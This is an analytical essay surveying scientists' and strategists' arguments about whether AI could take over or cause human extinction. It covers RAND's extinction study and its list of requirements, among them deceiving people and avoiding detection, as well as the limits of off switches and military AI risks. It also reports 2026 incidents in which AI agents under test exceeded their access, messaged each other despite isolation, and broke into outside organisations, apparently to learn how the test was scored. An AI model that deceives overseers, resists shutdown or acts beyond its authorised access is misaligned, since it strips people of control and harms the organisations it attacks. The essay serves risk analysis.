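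Even a few correct new proofs make "tape recorder" a poor description, because a tape recorder can only play back what already exists. Kaku could reply that the programs still combine methods from human papers, which is close to how Klainerman describes their work. But if splicing can produce new proofs, it is more powerful than Kaku suggested. His point about truth and falsehood is stronger, because AI systems still invent facts and references.

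Krauss, too, still has doubts. About ten years after his power calculation, Blaze Media's *Neither artificial nor intelligent* took its title from his description of AI.

### Klainerman's doubts about self-improvement

Klainerman's work on the equations of general relativity includes a proof that rotating black holes are stable. He accepts that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks that count as signs of intelligence. But he disputes the version of the first step that Hawking feared, in which machines improve themselves at a runaway pace.

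AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding program, rewrites its own code and tests each change on programming problems, and some of the changes make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. But people designed both systems' frameworks and chose what counts as an improvement. Klainerman thinks such systems are far from a "self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence".

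He compares the problem to making life in a laboratory. Chemists have synthesised a bacterial genome and got DNA to copy itself inside artificial compartments, but nobody has assembled a living cell from non-living chemicals. Reactions that work on their own can fail when other compounds are present. He thinks AI researchers may likewise have many of the parts of a self-improving system without being able to make them sustain one another.

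Klainerman's other argument starts from the fact that training pushes a system towards a target that people supply, such as predicting the next word. He asks what target would have led to calculus or genetics, and what series of small adjustments leads from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, people rather than AI agents will make the major advances that need new ideas.

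This is the most serious of the physicists' and mathematicians' objections to runaway improvement, but the question about targets has a good answer. Natural selection favors only reproduction, yet it produced brains that discovered general relativity. A crude target can therefore lead to a mind that invents new concepts, although evolution took a very long time to produce one. Klainerman can reject the example, because he doubts that the physical brain fully explains the mind. The physicist Sean Carroll takes the opposite view in *We Are All Machines That Think* (2015). As with Penrose, part of the disagreement about AI is a much older disagreement about the nature of the mind.

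The comparison with a cell is also flawed, because a laboratory gets its work done faster even when it is only half automated, whereas a half-finished cell is dead. Suppose AI does 80% of the work of AI research ten times as fast as people do, and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. Research that now takes ten years would then take 2.8. It would always take at least two years, however fast the machines became, so Klainerman is right that dependence on people would prevent a runaway explosion. But progress at three or four times the usual speed could still leave governments very little time to react.

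A takeover may not need new scientific concepts anyway. Hacking, fraud and bribery rely on methods that people already understand.

Klainerman calls fears of extinction "widely exaggerated", but he worries about people using AI to concentrate power, manipulate others or exercise force. He adds that failures of control matter even if nobody intends harm. He wants companies to build powerful tools instead of machines meant to surpass people in every intellectual capacity, and Aguirre, who is far more alarmed, recommends much the same.

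### Would a thinking machine be a person?

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, agrees with Tegmark that thinking is a form of computation. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, which summarizes a talk by Deutsch and Siskin, reports that he considers AGI inevitable but very hard to achieve, and sees no sign that it is imminent. He mainly disputes the second step, that powerful machines would pursue unintended aims.

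In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper in defining thinking as creating explanations, which a mind does by guessing and then criticising its guesses. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he said that no computer program could yet do this. He argues that a mind that can criticise any idea can also criticise its own goals. A chess program cannot question the goal of winning, but an AGI could stop mid-game and invent a better game. Deutsch therefore regards an AGI as a person, whose values would come from its upbringing and its own reflection, as a human's do.

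This is a problem for the fear of a brilliant machine with a stupid goal. A machine that can question its goal has no particular reason to keep it, while one that can't lacks the creativity to overcome opponents who keep thinking of new ways to stop it. Deutsch argues that forcing a mind into a single obsession makes it worse at dealing with unforeseen difficulties.

Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He would give them full rights and membership of an open society, and he thinks a mind built to obey would be a slave, "morally entitled to rebel". According to Audible's podcast listing for *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, his view is that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

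However, a system might be able to do great harm without being a person in Deutsch's sense. The agent that ran to the coin's old position had an unintended goal and could not reflect on it. Chess programs can't reflect on their goals either, yet they beat the most creative human players. Chess has fixed rules, unlike the real world, so much depends on how closely gaining power resembles chess. The mathematics done with AI in 2026 falls somewhere between chess and the real world. Klainerman describes AI proposing approaches to a proof and changing course when one fails, which looks a little like conjecture and criticism, though people chose the problems.

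Creative people can also do excellent work towards goals that others force on them. The Soviet secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and made him design a bomber in custody. The bomber became one of the better Soviet aircraft of the Second World War.

Deutsch also denies that AGIs would outclass us as we outclass insects. Any general-purpose computer can run any computation another can, given enough time and memory, so he concludes that people can think anything an AGI can. When the interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast raised the case of people who could never explain quantum computing, Deutsch replied that if the limitation is common, it lies in their software, not their brains. But time matters in a conflict. If a chess program examines ten million positions a second, a person checking one position a second without sleep would need almost four months to repeat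 one second of its work. Deutsch expects technology to equalise speed and memory, and it might, but the machines could have the advantage for years before then.

AI companies train their systems with rewards and penalties, which he says would be poison to a thinking mind. He is not worried about today's programs because he is sure they do not think. If he is wrong, or if a later system begins to think without anyone noticing, his own argument implies that it would rebel.

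### Switching the machine off

Krauss also disputes the fourth step. In his 2015 essay, he compared a thinking machine to a helpful partner. He wrote that any partnership involves some loss of control, and that if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, "we sever it". He saw no difference between a human partner and a machine. This is a natural view because every AI system needs electricity and runs on hardware that someone owns, and the owner can switch off an ordinary program in a data centre.

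An off switch works less well against a system that expects it to be used. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the fear that a sufficiently autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. If the system has deceived its owner, the owner has no reason to switch it off.

Deutsch quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that software is practically immortal because it is easy to copy, so people have nothing to threaten it with. Deutsch answers that copying is expensive because every running copy needs hardware, and that courts could fine a criminal AGI. That might restrain a machine that pays for its computers, but one running on stolen computers avoids the expense.

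People may also be unwilling to use the switch. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock lists precautions that AI researchers urged in 2023, such as keeping AI development off outside networks and preventing AI from writing code or controlling devices. He is sure companies will never adopt them, because they sell AI partly to write code and run other systems. Stock does not believe in the doomsday scenarios.

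The astrophysicist Martin Rees (2015), in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, pointed out that cities would be paralysed without electricity and that supermarket shelves would be empty within days if supply chains failed. If an AI system ran a national grid and its operators began to suspect it, shutting it down would certainly cause an immediate blackout, while waiting might do no harm, so every day they would have a reason to wait. Krauss's comparison with a partner applies here too, since people stay in bad partnerships when leaving would do them too much harm.

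People can use the switch in time only if they notice the problem, a condition Krauss himself has identified. In Big Think's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*, he said the dangers of AI come mostly from people who overestimate their devices and think they don't need more control and monitoring.

### Martin Rees's ranking of the dangers

Rees, a former Astronomer Royal, has warned about technological catastrophe for decades, yet he is "very skeptical" of an AI takeover, according to Keen On America. He ranks engineered diseases and the collapse of networks first among near-term technological threats. Dangerous biology needs only small equipment that also has innocent uses, unlike a nuclear bomb, which takes large special-purpose facilities that others can detect. In the University of Bath's *The World in 2050 and Beyond* (2017), he expected "bioerror and bioterror" to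 be a concern within 10 or 15 years, and he took the danger seriously enough to bet on it.

Rees still includes AI on his list of risks. Rees (2023) wrote that AI handles fast-changing, data-rich networks better than people do, and he called for regulation and thorough testing before wide deployment. Introducing an interview with him, CSER said he considers AI one of the foremost existential risks. That is consistent with doubting an AI takeover if he mainly fears that people will misuse AI or that systems everybody depends on will break down.

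Rees's claim is about priorities, and it does not refute any of the four steps. It is harder to attack than Penrose's or Deutsch's because it requires no theory of the mind. But the later danger is no smaller because another arrives sooner. The two are also difficult to separate, since AI could make biological weapons easier to design, and a country that cannot run its networks without AI has already given up some control. Some remedies help with both. If engineers can still operate a power grid by hand, the grid is safer from an ordinary software fault, and they can switch off an AI system they no longer trust.

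## Could an AI kill everyone? What did RAND find when it tested the idea?

Hinton was reluctant to speculate about how an AI system could kill everyone, but three researchers at RAND had already tried to work it out. In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI system could use any of three possible causes of global disaster to kill every human being.

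RAND made its name in the Cold War by working out how to avoid a nuclear catastrophe, so studying extinction was close to its usual work. In a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND (2024) had also assessed the risks from AI alongside those from asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) records a panel discussion in which three staff members raised different fears about AI, none of them about a machine that kills everyone. Benjamin Boudreaux described a "slow-moving catastrophe" that weakens institutions and people's control over their own lives. Jonathan Welburn's worst case was a small class of owners holding all the wealth and making all the decisions. Jeff Alstott worried about people using technical knowledge to bring back smallpox.

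Vermeer proposed the extinction study even though he saw pandemics and nuclear war as more real threats than "AI doom", as he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The one-sentence statement of 2023 had grouped AI with those two dangers. Forecasters were also publishing estimates of the risk, often between 0 and 10% by 2100. He thought these were of little use for making policy and wanted to know how AI would actually cause extinction.

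### The method and the definition

The RAND team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to disprove this. For each cause of disaster, they asked what an AI system would have to do to kill everyone and what would get in its way. They analysed these scenarios on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* calls the work wargaming.

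The RAND researchers asked whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. In terms of the four-step case for a takeover, they assumed the system had unintended aims and examined whether it could get the means to act and whether people could stop it.

RAND counted only human extinction as success, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not qualify. Vermeer notes that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An attack that left 5,000 of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people alive would therefore have failed, even though it killed all but one person in 1.6 million.

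The word "conclusively" also matters, because the hypothesis stood even if the authors couldn't decide whether a scenario would work. Such a scenario could still be dangerous.

### Nuclear war

Vermeer considers the extreme case, in which an AI system launches all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The explosions could not reach everybody because people are too spread out, and there are too few warheads for fallout to ruin all the usable farmland. Farmland and pasture cover roughly 48 million square kilometres, so each warhead would have to ruin about 4,000 square kilometres, one and a half times the size of Luxembourg.

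That leaves nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Vermeer argues that even if an AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Nuclear winter is the least certain part of the nuclear analysis. According to Johns Hopkins APL (2023), a laboratory that does research for the US government, it is unsettled how much would burn and how much of the smoke would rise into the stratosphere. Depending on these and other unknowns, the result could be a severe winter or one that people barely notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* gives a much grimmer forecast, in which most humans and large animals starve in a mass extinction like the one that ended the dinosaurs.

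RAND could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". That verdict would stand even if "most humans" died, since a 99% death toll would leave about 82 million people alive.

That verdict depends mainly on what the weapons can do, and much less on whether anyone could stop an AI system from setting them off. RAND describes three ways an AI system might start a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI system could mislead the people who decide, with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it could break into the control systems at some future time when safeguards are weak. RAND's conclusion would still hold if a nuclear war started in one of these ways and killed five billion people.

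### Engineered disease

The RAND team was less sure about disease. Past plagues have killed enormous numbers of people without permanently ending any large society, and Vermeer calculated that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. But the team thought someone could probably design diseases that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly.

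The AI system would struggle to kill the people the disease didn't reach. Communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the system would have to find them and kill them in some other way. It would need human helpers or robots capable of general physical work. But the helpers would be dying too, as would the people who run power stations and repair data centres. RAND's researchers expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down before everyone was dead.

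RAND's researchers "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction by this route, and could not determine whether it was likely. Isolated communities will always be an obstacle because they are hard to reach, but the shortage of capable robots may not last.

### Deliberate heating of the climate

RAND's researchers think an AI that only sped up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people.

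The RAND researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of their hypothesis. They did not fully abandon the hypothesis, because they found it unclear what AI would contribute when people could do the same thing without it.

The physics of this route would work, but keeping it secret would be difficult. If the system needed 300 million tonnes and spread production over twenty years, it would have to make 15 million tonnes a year, store all of it and explain it to the factories' workers, customers and inspectors. Leaks could also expose the production. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned industrial gas had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others traced much of the rise to eastern China. If the factories leaked one part in a thousand, they would release 15,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than that. But the real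 rise had begun around 2012, so the scientists took years to report it.

The authors accept that a capable attacker would probably combine the three methods, since a disease would not need to be as lethal if the attacker had another way to kill the survivors. They add that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might come later even if the attack itself did not cause it.

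### What an AI system would need

From the three scenarios, the authors drew up a list of what an AI system would need to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
4. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection for long enough

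Vermeer says that a system missing any of the four would fail, but he thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to, because companies are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already seen signs that it can scheme and deceive.

The list describes a machine acting alone. If a group of people wanted everyone dead, they could supply the objective themselves, and an obedient system could help with the other items on it, at least until the group died too.

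RAND also concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. This is convincing for the methods in the report, which require deliberate steps such as producing hundreds of millions of tonnes of a rare gas or hunting down the last survivors of a plague. It is less convincing as a general rule. In Tegmark's story about the dam, the ants drown although nobody set out to kill them. Machines that ran the world's industry for their own purposes might likewise make the planet unfit for people as a side effect, but only after a takeover, which RAND did not study in this report.

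Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and doing more research on AI safety. These modest measures would be worth taking even if AI never threatened anyone, which is a good reason to recommend them.

His case against halting AI development is weaker. He argues that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about the benefits of AI. But somebody who values those benefits highly might still wait ten years for them to avoid a 5% chance of losing everything, and would probably refuse to wait if the chance were one in a million. So the choice depends on the probability of disaster, which the team had decided not to estimate.

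### The objection that killing is the wrong test

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied to the report the following month. It mainly objected that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. It argued that an AI system that gained control in a similar way would then have unlimited time to kill everyone else, by any method.

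The objection removes much of RAND's list of requirements. A system that rules over living people doesn't have to run without maintainers, because it can pay or force them to keep working. After the Dutch surrender, civil servants kept running the country under German occupation. The system also doesn't need to aim for extinction, because any aim that conflicts with people staying in charge would be enough.

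Most of the obstacles in the three scenarios become smaller as well. Inspectors can't expose a secret gas factory if they answer to the system that built it. A village can't isolate itself from a system that controls its food and electricity. Robots that don't exist on the day of the takeover could be built thirty years later. RAND's findings therefore can't show that the overall risk of extinction from AI is low, and anyone who quotes them that way leaves out the case that worries many AI researchers most.

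However, Rotterdam is a less helpful example than it first appears, because the Dutch surrendered to a German army that was already deep inside their country and could carry out its threat to bomb Utrecht next. To gain a comparable hold over people, an AI system would still need access to important physical systems or a great talent for persuasion, the two items on RAND's list that the objection does not remove. The Observatory suggests that a system could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them, but it concedes that this is speculative.

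Unlimited time would give the system an opportunity to kill everyone, but it wouldn't give it a reason to. Wanting the land and energy that people use might be a reason, but the system might not want either.

The objection also doesn't support forecasts with a short deadline, such as Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of an AI takeover within ten years, and that one takeover in four kills everyone in that period. The chance of extinction within the decade is then 5%. If the killing usually takes a century, the chance is close to zero, even though the takeover is just as likely. So a high ten-year figure requires an AI to kill everyone quickly, which RAND found very difficult.

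The Observatory also complained that RAND had limited a superintelligent attacker to methods that three researchers could think of. This is a fair warning, though no study could avoid the problem. But if the possibility of unknown methods were always enough to justify the fear, no finding about known methods could ever reduce it. It seems more sensible to use RAND's results to lower the estimated risk from the methods it examined, while still allowing for some risk from those it didn't.

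Later that year, Vermeer (2025) turned to a case closer to the Observatory's. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* considers what a government could do about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. He examined setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet and releasing specialised AI tools to fight it. The pulse and the internet shutdown would both hurt people badly, since they would damage systems that hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, also ran an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, as part of RAND's wider work on AGI and national security.

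### Collapse is not extinction

Naming the outcomes separately resolves some of this dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse, in which people may still be alive but have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.

Vermeer's imaginary plague leaves 800,000 survivors, which RAND treats as proof that the attack failed. For Sienicki and Sienicki, that depends on whether the survivors can recover. The plague would be a horrifying but temporary disaster if they recovered over a few thousand years, but if they never could, humanity would have lost nearly everything that people who worry about extinction want to protect.

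The paper supports RAND on one important point, which is that extinction needs an argument of its own. It sets out a typical chain of events:

- An AI system, or people using one, set off something harmful.
- The effects reach the real world and spread widely.
- People fail to intervene in time.
- The damage becomes a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
- Attempts to preserve what is left, or to recover, fail as well.

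Evidence that one step towards human extinction could happen is not evidence that the next could. A successful cyberattack on a power grid, for example, shows that attackers can cut the power, but provides very little evidence about whether engineers could restore it.

People could also be disempowered without a disaster, by gradually handing decisions over to machines. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, thinks this is already happening. "We are handing over more and more power to it," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But delegating decisions doesn't by itself disempower people, as long as they can still reverse it.

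Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophe requires no hostility or intention to harm. This is compatible with RAND's claim, which covers only extinction by the methods it studied. Their argument also covers collapse and disempowerment.

They express the general worry as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t, and C_control(t) is people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap widens if the first quantity grows faster than the second, but a wider gap might still leave a safe margin, and there is no agreed scale for either quantity. The paper treats the formula as shorthand and gives no probability of extinction. It is useful for checking the argument behind a warning, but much less useful for deciding how worried to be.

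### The break-ins of 2026

When RAND's report came out, an AI with the capabilities it listed was hypothetical. In July 2026, real systems did part of what the list requires. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without authorisation, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

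Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

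These incidents are most relevant to gaining control of outside systems. AI agents got into real-world computers that the agents' developers had no right to use. But they did not get control of weapons, power stations or chemical plants, and RAND's scenarios need control of physical equipment on an enormous scale.

The evidence on whether AI agents can avoid detection is mixed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). It is alarming that the agents' developer took about a week to recognise what they had done, but the victim had noticed much sooner. A plot to stockpile greenhouse gases would have to stay hidden for years from many people who could walk into the factories and look.

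Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents aimed to kill anyone. METR concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack still supports the second step of the takeover case, because nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company to learn about a test. The coin-seeking agent's similar mistake was harmless because it happened in a game, but here the unintended aim led to a serious break-in.

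No AI has yet shown that it can run without people. The agents depended on computers that people owned, powered and repaired, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it understood what had happened.

Vermeer has not become more alarmed. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he says that forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because they all rely on assumptions that nobody can test. The column also claims that the systems were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. The claim about the handlers' conduct is largely fair, since these were tests of hacking and at least some were badly set up. But the claim of control is odd, because the agents' own developer took a week to find out what they had done. The column also suggests that RAND's team thought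 extinction threats probably should be ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with a report that called one of its three scenarios a true extinction threat.

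## What do military officers and strategists fear from AI?

Vermeer's team at RAND imagined an AI system that set out to kill everyone. Most defence specialists who write about AI worry instead that it will help start a war between countries. It could do that without any aims of its own, and people would do most of the killing.

RAND had studied this danger several years earlier, in three workshops in May and June 2017 on how AI might affect the nuclear balance by 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants, including nuclear-weapon experts from the US national laboratories, prominent AI researchers, and officials from the Army and the State Department. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that participants seemed to agree that advanced AI could badly weaken nuclear stability, but disagreed about how.

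Geist and Lohn sorted the experts' opinions into three camps. "Complacents", who tended to focus on the technology, thought that tasks such as finding hidden missiles would be too hard for AI even in 2040. "Alarmists" thought AI would upset the nuclear balance, and some opposed any use of algorithms in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" expected enemies to trick any AI system, and thought this could make war more or less likely.

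### A war nobody chose

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after a surprise attack. Russia and China therefore keep many of their missiles on mobile launchers, which are hard for an enemy to find and destroy. AI might find them by combining satellite images, drone video and other data.

Even after a launcher is found, it can drive away while the weapon is in the air. Geist and Lohn report that an attacker would need three of the largest American submarine warheads, arriving after a ten-minute flight, to be confident of destroying one launcher. One or two nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby could do it. So even a country with excellent AI would have to move its weapons close to its rival's territory, where the rival would see them.

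From there, a war could start like this:

1. One country builds an AI system to track its rival's missiles.
2. The rival can't tell how well the system works and has to assume the worst.
3. To avoid losing its missiles on the ground, the rival prepares to fire them as soon as its sensors detect an attack.
4. A crisis begins, perhaps over an island or a shot-down aircraft, and the first country moves weapons closer to strengthen its hand.
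5. The rival's warning software mistakes something harmless for an attack, and its leaders have a few minutes to decide.
6. They fire, and the other side responds to an attack that is now real.

Every decision here makes some sense to the people who make it, and the risk exists even if the tracking system doesn't work. Geist said in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* that AI could make people trigger-happy "even though the humans are still quote-unquote in control".

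The fifth step has nearly happened. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles and rated the warning highly reliable. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and his technicians could not find them on radar. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov knew that it had glitches and that his superiors had rushed it into service. An officer who had watched an AI system outperform the staff in every exercise for five years would have less reason to doubt it.

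Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, has described a "flash war", in which two countries' drones or cyber defences respond to each other in fractions of a second and a small clash could grow before any commander knows about it. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9% within minutes before they mostly recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel obviously mistaken trades, but nobody can do that for two armies at war.

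Scharre's comparison works best for cyberattacks and fights between drones. It works less well for nuclear war, because no country is known to let software launch its nuclear weapons. A flash war would more plausibly be the crisis in the fourth step, which people would have very little time to handle.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, also consider AI around nuclear weapons much more dangerous than "killer robots". They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They don't expect autonomous weapons to cause one in the near term, because armies could not make and pay for enough of them. They also point out that such weapons are less new than people think. Navies used torpedoes that homed in on sound in the Second World War,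 and dozens of navies have automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

Geist and Lohn did not estimate the probability of an AI-assisted nuclear war, and their participants thought AI could also make one less likely. Better warning systems, for example, would produce fewer false alarms. One very optimistic idea was to show an enemy the algorithm that advises on escalation, so that the enemy could not misjudge what would provoke a response. But the enemy might then do everything short of that. The participants expected the greatest danger just after each new capability appears, when commanders know least about how it fails.

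### How much protection does a human decision give?

American commanders have insisted that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that he strongly favoured AI throughout the military except in nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders decide but must never make those decisions for them. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed the same year that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

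Cold War history is mostly reassuring. Geist and Lohn report that neither superpower wanted to entrust nuclear launch decisions to computers, partly because leaders guarded that power jealously. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would automatically fire its surviving missiles if it lost contact with the leadership, but seems to have chosen one that passed the decision to officers in the field.

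But these promises cover only the final decision. A president who relies on AI to say whether missiles are coming, what the enemy intends and which response would end the war has little left to decide alone. At the 2017 workshops, some participants were sure that leaders would never let a computer influence them this way, while others could easily imagine it. The disagreement seemed to depend on age. The younger participants were more comfortable with the idea, and they are likely to be in charge by 2040.

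An AI adviser would have to learn from simulations and exercises, because two nuclear-armed sides have never fought a nuclear war. Human advisers lack this experience too, but they are harder to fool with the methods Geist and Lohn describe. An enemy could tamper with the AI's training data, or find a pattern of launches that it classifies as safe while real missiles are in the air.

For other weapons, the commitment to human control is weaker. Pentagon directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always mean that a person approves each shot. Scharre led the group that drafted the original in 2012. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s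 $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports. His example was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. The Pentagon wanted to increase the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

A 90-second limit is a good argument for automatic missile defence, where a mistaken interception would probably kill nobody, but not for automatic attack. The pressure Scharre describes applies to both, though, because a side that waits for human approval will lose some fights to one that doesn't.

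American officials, current and former, have taken different positions on how much to delegate to AI. In May 2026, Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force cadets not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). In July, Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had flown in an AI-piloted F-16, compared machines with human operators and concluded, "Let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). The two positions may be compatible, since the military can let a computer fly an aircraft without letting it decide whether to go to war.

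The Pentagon has also fought over this question with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The company refused to lift its bans on using its Claude model for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. In Fox News' *Pentagon’s AI battle*, a Pentagon veteran wanted a person to remain in the chain of decisions that leads to a killing, but he did not think a private company should have a veto over how the country defends itself.

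### Where loss of control fits among the dangers

An accidental war caused by software would not be an AI takeover, because the surviving humans would still be in charge. Strategists who look further ahead, to AGI, do count loss of control as a risk, usually one among several.

The clearest example is a RAND paper of February 2025 by Jim Mitre, who had helped the Pentagon set up its central AI office, and the engineer Joel Predd. Mitre presented it to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, named these problems:

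1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't reply in kind.
2. **Systemic shifts.** It might change what wins wars, for instance by favouring those who search over those who hide, and so change which countries are powerful.
3. **Empowered nonexperts.** It might teach people without training how to make dangerous weapons.
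4. **Artificial entities.** It might act independently in the world, in ways its makers did not intend, and in the extreme case resist being switched off.
5. **Instability.** The race to build it might lead countries into a war, even if they are wrong about what it can do.

Loss of control comes under the fourth problem. In the other four, people still give the orders or at least make the mistakes. Mitre and Predd did not estimate whether or when AGI might arrive, but they argued that the government should prepare for it because it is plausible and would matter so much.

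Their most useful point is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. In an interview published by RAND, Mitre gave the example of a crash programme to build AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It would help the United States stay ahead, but it might provoke China into racing. A moratorium until people know how to control the technology would deal with the problem of a rogue AI, but another country might use the time to get ahead. Mitre also thought that technologists who raise the alarm are "a little out of their depth" on national security, and that many security specialists don't know where the technology is going.

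Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Clinton and a member of RAND's board, doubts that AGI is a helpful idea. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that AI advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and that nobody should expect a single system to arrive and overturn everything. He was more concerned about software that finds flaws in other software. Whoever has it first can repair their own systems and plant hidden weaknesses in an enemy's, but the advantage soon disappears. He thought the Pentagon already knew this and needed to "get out of bed" and act on it.

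Despite his impatience, Danzig does not think new weapons are safe. In *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report for Scharre's think tank, he argued that military superiority is not the same as security, because countries that race to field complicated technologies will sometimes lose control of them through accidents, unforeseen interactions or sabotage. People could lose control of their own equipment in this way many times without machines taking over. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 fit his description well.

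### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a way to live with the AI race. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. None of the three is a soldier, but their main idea comes from nuclear strategy.

During the Cold War, neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something similar is developing around AI. A country that tries to build a superintelligence before anyone else could lose control of it, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps dominate them all. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

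Rival states could secretly sabotage the system's training and, if that failed, physically attack the data centres. A government that expected this would have little to gain from a sudden dash for superintelligence, so it would hold back. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It doesn't depend on leaders taking a machine takeover seriously, because fear of a rival's success would be enough.

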